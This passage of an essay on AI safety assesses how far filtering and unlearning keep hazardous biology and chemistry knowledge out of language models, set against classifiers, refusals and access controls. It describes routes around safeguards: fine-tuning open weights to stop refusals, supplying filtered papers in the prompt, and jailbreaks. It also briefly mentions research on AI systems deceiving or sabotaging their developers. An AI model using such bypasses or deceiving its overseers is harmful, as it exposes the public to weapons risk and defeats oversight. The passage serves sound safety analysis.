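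The largest model had 382 million parameters. The table compares it with an ordinary model trained on the same text. The biography score is the share of claims that a reference source supports, with a penalty for short answers. In the other test, the model completes a factual statement.

| Model | Biographies | Factual statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Model with database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
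| Same model, database disconnected | 12.8% | 38.5% |

With its database, the small model came close to Llama 2 7B, which scored 34.0% on biographies. It did about as well as the ordinary model on five tests of general language understanding. On TOFU, a model with 1 billion parameters forgot ten invented authors when the researchers deleted those authors' entries from its database. Without further training, it passed the benchmark's statistical test and kept its other abilities.

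Zhao and colleagues take the drop in performance after disconnecting the database as evidence that the model stored few of the facts itself. But without its database, the model still wrote biographies almost as accurately as the ordinary model and completed about three-quarters as many statements. It may have guessed some answers from context, such as a person's nationality from their name. It had probably memorized others anyway, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights. If the marking step missed a fact, the model would store it in its weights as usual, so this approach also depends on labels.

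### Facts that don't fit in a separate store

An entry with a name, a relation and a value can hold a birthday or a boiling point, but it can't easily hold an explanation of why an experiment failed. Zhao and colleagues list knowledge that doesn't fit such entries as an unsolved problem. *Co-LMLM* (2026) loosens the format by moving passages of factual text into an index with no fixed categories and training the model to decide when to search it. This could cover more kinds of fact, but the developer would still have to find every passage that reveals a dangerous one.

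The model can also still reason from the entries that remain after one is deleted. If a developer deleted hexane's boiling point, the model could estimate it from the entries for pentane and heptane, unless the developer deleted those harmless facts too.

The general biology used in both weapons and medicine is even harder to separate. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a narrower part of this knowledge than filtering can, but they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it.

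## What removal protects against in released models

Anthropic and OpenAI protect their hosted models, which people use through the companies' own systems, mainly by controlling access to hazardous knowledge. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, so it has more reason to keep the knowledge out of the weights. How much protection this gives depends on whether the model can look up the missing facts or work them out.

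### Open-weight models

OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, two open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the filtering focused on biosecurity and reused filters from GPT-4o, a hosted model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the same models, reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half.

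Halving a dataset affects rare facts most. If OpenAI dropped half the documents at random, a detail found in only one document had a 50% chance of disappearing, while a detail found in ten had less than a 0.1% chance. Harmless details would have disappeared at the same rate as dangerous ones, and the model would still have learned the science that many documents repeat.

After pretraining, OpenAI trained the models to refuse dangerous requests and resist *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. OpenAI does not mention unlearning in its account of these steps. It acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the models to stop refusing, and that it could not then revoke their access.

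To test the worst case, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for harmful use. Its internal safety group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" level for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card defines that level as meaningful help for a novice trying to cause severe biological harm. The result doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because OpenAI didn't run the same test on an unfiltered version of the model.

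On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Someone who found that gpt-oss lacked a dangerous fact could therefore have tried another model. Filtering dangerous facts out of one open-weight model does little for public safety if equally capable models contain them.

Other developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Outsiders can't tell from such statements which facts a model is missing.

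### Hosted models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology. Mythos is for vetted people and organizations and relaxes some of those safeguards. Any hazardous biology that Mythos can supply from memory is therefore also in Fable's weights.

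Mythos's weights seem to hold a lot of dangerous knowledge. The model scored 58% on an updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an average of 22.1% for experts. As a precaution, Anthropic treats the model as able to give people with a basic technical education significant help in making a known chemical or biological weapon.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the biological safeguards for its most capable models. Classifiers check prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Vetted customers can get exemptions, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many questions, searches for jailbreaks that people are sharing or selling, and protects the weights against theft. Nothing on the published list removes knowledge from a model, although Anthropic redacted one entry.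 The shorter list in the September system card doesn't include removal either.

Anthropic has tested removal by filtering pretraining data, but Chen and colleagues do not say that the company trained any released Claude model on the filtered data.

OpenAI also relies heavily on controlling access. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published before the release, lists as safeguards training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity, and tighter limits on who can use the most advanced security functions.

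A developer can correct these controls after release. When the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 flag a biology question, the system switches to a less capable model. This had been happening to many people who asked harmless questions, such as what a lab result meant. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August reduced these switches by about 85% in testing. If Anthropic had filtered too much biology out of the training data, it would have had to train the model on the missing text to correct the mistake.

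Controls outside the weights can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the filters for dangerous biology and the logging of flagged conversations. From May 2025 to April 2026, it applied to about 50,000 contractors whom outside vendors had hired to give feedback on Claude's answers. Many of those vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to make a known weapon.

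Anthropic later had another Claude model search the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the dangerous facts had been removed from the model, it would not have had them on the contractors' platform either, whatever the platform's settings.

Even when monitoring works, it may not reveal what a person intends. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disrupted five possible cases of work that could support biological weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent in order to study them, which may have a legitimate purpose. The company acknowledged that intent is hard to judge when skilled users hide their motives. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says the misuse it found took place between December 2025 and August 2026, and none of the biological cases involved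 Fable or Mythos.

### When the prompt supplies the fact

A user can give a model a document that its developer filtered out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. For each abstract, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write one multiple-choice question that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

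The filtered models lacked facts but could still read, like the language model after the curvature edit. However, O'Brien and colleagues had asked for questions that were trivial to answer with the abstract, so their test shows only that the models could find an answer in the text they were given. Following a long procedure or explaining why it failed would be much harder.

Circuit breaking did better on this test because the treated models could not use the abstracts well. Combining it with filtering covered both weaknesses, but fine-tuning the model and also supplying the abstract defeated every combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried. Anyone who has an open-weight model, the right documents and some skill at fine-tuning can carry out this attack.

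An Anthropic trial suggests that a model can give an attacker substantially more help than internet searches alone. Participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans from a control group with internet access but no Claude scored 25% on an expert rubric. Plans from participants who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, although every one of these participants made critical errors. O'Brien and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a model with a search tool probably gives an attacker little extra help, because a person could run the same searches without it.

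The trial does not show where the extra help came from. Claude may have supplied obscure facts from memory, or it may have explained published material and organized it into a plan. Removing facts would prevent only the first kind of help. To distinguish between them, Anthropic would have to repeat the trial with a filtered model that could search the web.

A hosted model's ability to use facts it is given could be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could leave hazardous knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a database that the model can search only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get full answers, and the public version would have neither the facts nor access to them. If Anthropic had used this design, the faulty setting on the contractors' platform would not by itself have exposed the database's contents.

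### When the model works it out

A model may also infer a fact that no document in its training data states. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. It had combined hints from many training examples, none of which a filter would have flagged.

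This kind of inference was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated structures. The model had also learned about Paris before the experiment began, so the hints only had to identify the city. By contrast, a model can only guess an exact temperature that appeared in a single laboratory report, unless the remaining documents contain enough information to determine it.

Inference also limits what a developer can remove. Suppose one document says that a factory uses a certain pump, and another says that only one company, which it names, makes that pump. A model that has memorized both facts can infer who supplies the factory. The developer could prevent this by removing one of the facts, but both are harmless and may be needed to answer other questions. Weakening the model's ability to combine facts would make it worse at almost everything. The developer could also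 train it not to combine these two, but a reworded question or a little fine-tuning would probably get around that.

Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model that has lost one way of making a chemical might suggest another, starting from different materials. They describe this as a risk and do not report having seen it happen. The risk follows from how chemists use general principles to devise recipes, because deleting one recipe does not delete those principles.

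Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 give some idea of what a capable model can work out. In one exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant disease specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The model made up for much of the specialist knowledge that the microbiologists lacked.

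Other tests showed that exact details can still be a problem. Experts who used the model to plan chemical and biological attacks found that it guessed some yields and doses and sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, even though participants generally had web search. People who knew enough to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others built them into their plans. A missing number may therefore be a bigger obstacle for a novice, who is less likely to notice that the model has made one up.

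Nobody had deliberately removed those figures, and Anthropic notes that the errors may have been worse in the version the experts used, which had no safeguards. Still, the errors suggest that good reasoning does not always make up for not knowing a specific measurement.

A model's skill at finding new facts is harder to remove. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model found previously unknown security flaws in testing, so removing every published flaw from its training data would not have removed its ability to find more.

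### Which dangers each argument fits

The case for removal is that it doesn't require recognizing dangerous requests. Refusals and classifiers depend on each prompt being judged correctly, even when an attacker has designed it to look harmless. Anthropic wrote in February that many publicly known jailbreaks defeat refusals in most current models that lack protective classifiers. If a fact is absent from the weights, no wording will extract it unless the prompt supplies or implies it.

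Removal would also protect a hosted model after a theft. Anthropic believes its security would stop most attackers from stealing the weights of its most capable models, but not sophisticated insiders or state-backed groups. A thief could get around the classifiers and refusals just as if the company had published the weights. But state-backed groups may have their own experts and so depend less on the model's knowledge.

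Removal is in one respect easier to test than resistance to jailbreaks. If testers fail to find a jailbreak, someone else may still find one. Deeb and Roger's retraining test can show directly that a model still holds isolated facts. A low score is weaker evidence that the facts are gone, but with filtering, the developer can also check by searching the training data for them.

Removal is most useful for a precise detail that appears in few documents, is hard to find online and does not follow from ordinary science. Removing such a detail should reduce the model's accuracy only slightly, and an attacker without the source would have trouble putting it back. Removal is especially useful for open-weight models, because the developer cannot block requests after release. It is much less useful for a fact that anyone can find with a short search, since the user can paste it into the prompt.

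Critics of removal are mostly concerned with broader knowledge. Cooper and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that deleting data from a model does not stop it from producing equivalent output, because it can draw on other things it has learned. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, since a request to delete personal data covers specific, identifiable items. Controlling what a model can do is harder because the model can rebuild an ability from harmless knowledge.

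This argument applies well to general chemistry, much of virology and computer security. A programmer, for example, needs to understand how attacks work to write secure code, so removing this knowledge thoroughly would harm legitimate users. The developer of a hosted model can instead give the knowledge to some users and withhold it from others, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable, but the developer of an open-weight model has to make the same choice for everyone.

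Laboratory troubleshooting falls between these cases, since it draws on both obscure details and general biology. If a developer filtered out the obscure details and the model still did well on troubleshooting questions, that would suggest it was reasoning from what remained.

Filtering seems less suited to changing how a model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers removed toxic or other harmful text from the training data. Some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate into harmful behavior than models trained on everything, even though all had received safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise information to answer a question about a pathogen, but not to be rude or to attempt a harmful task.

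That distinction also matters for a proposal from Chen and colleagues to filter out research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers. They hope this would make models both less able and less inclined to do such things. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering is more likely to keep a model from learning a particular technique than to change whether it would try to deceive anyone.
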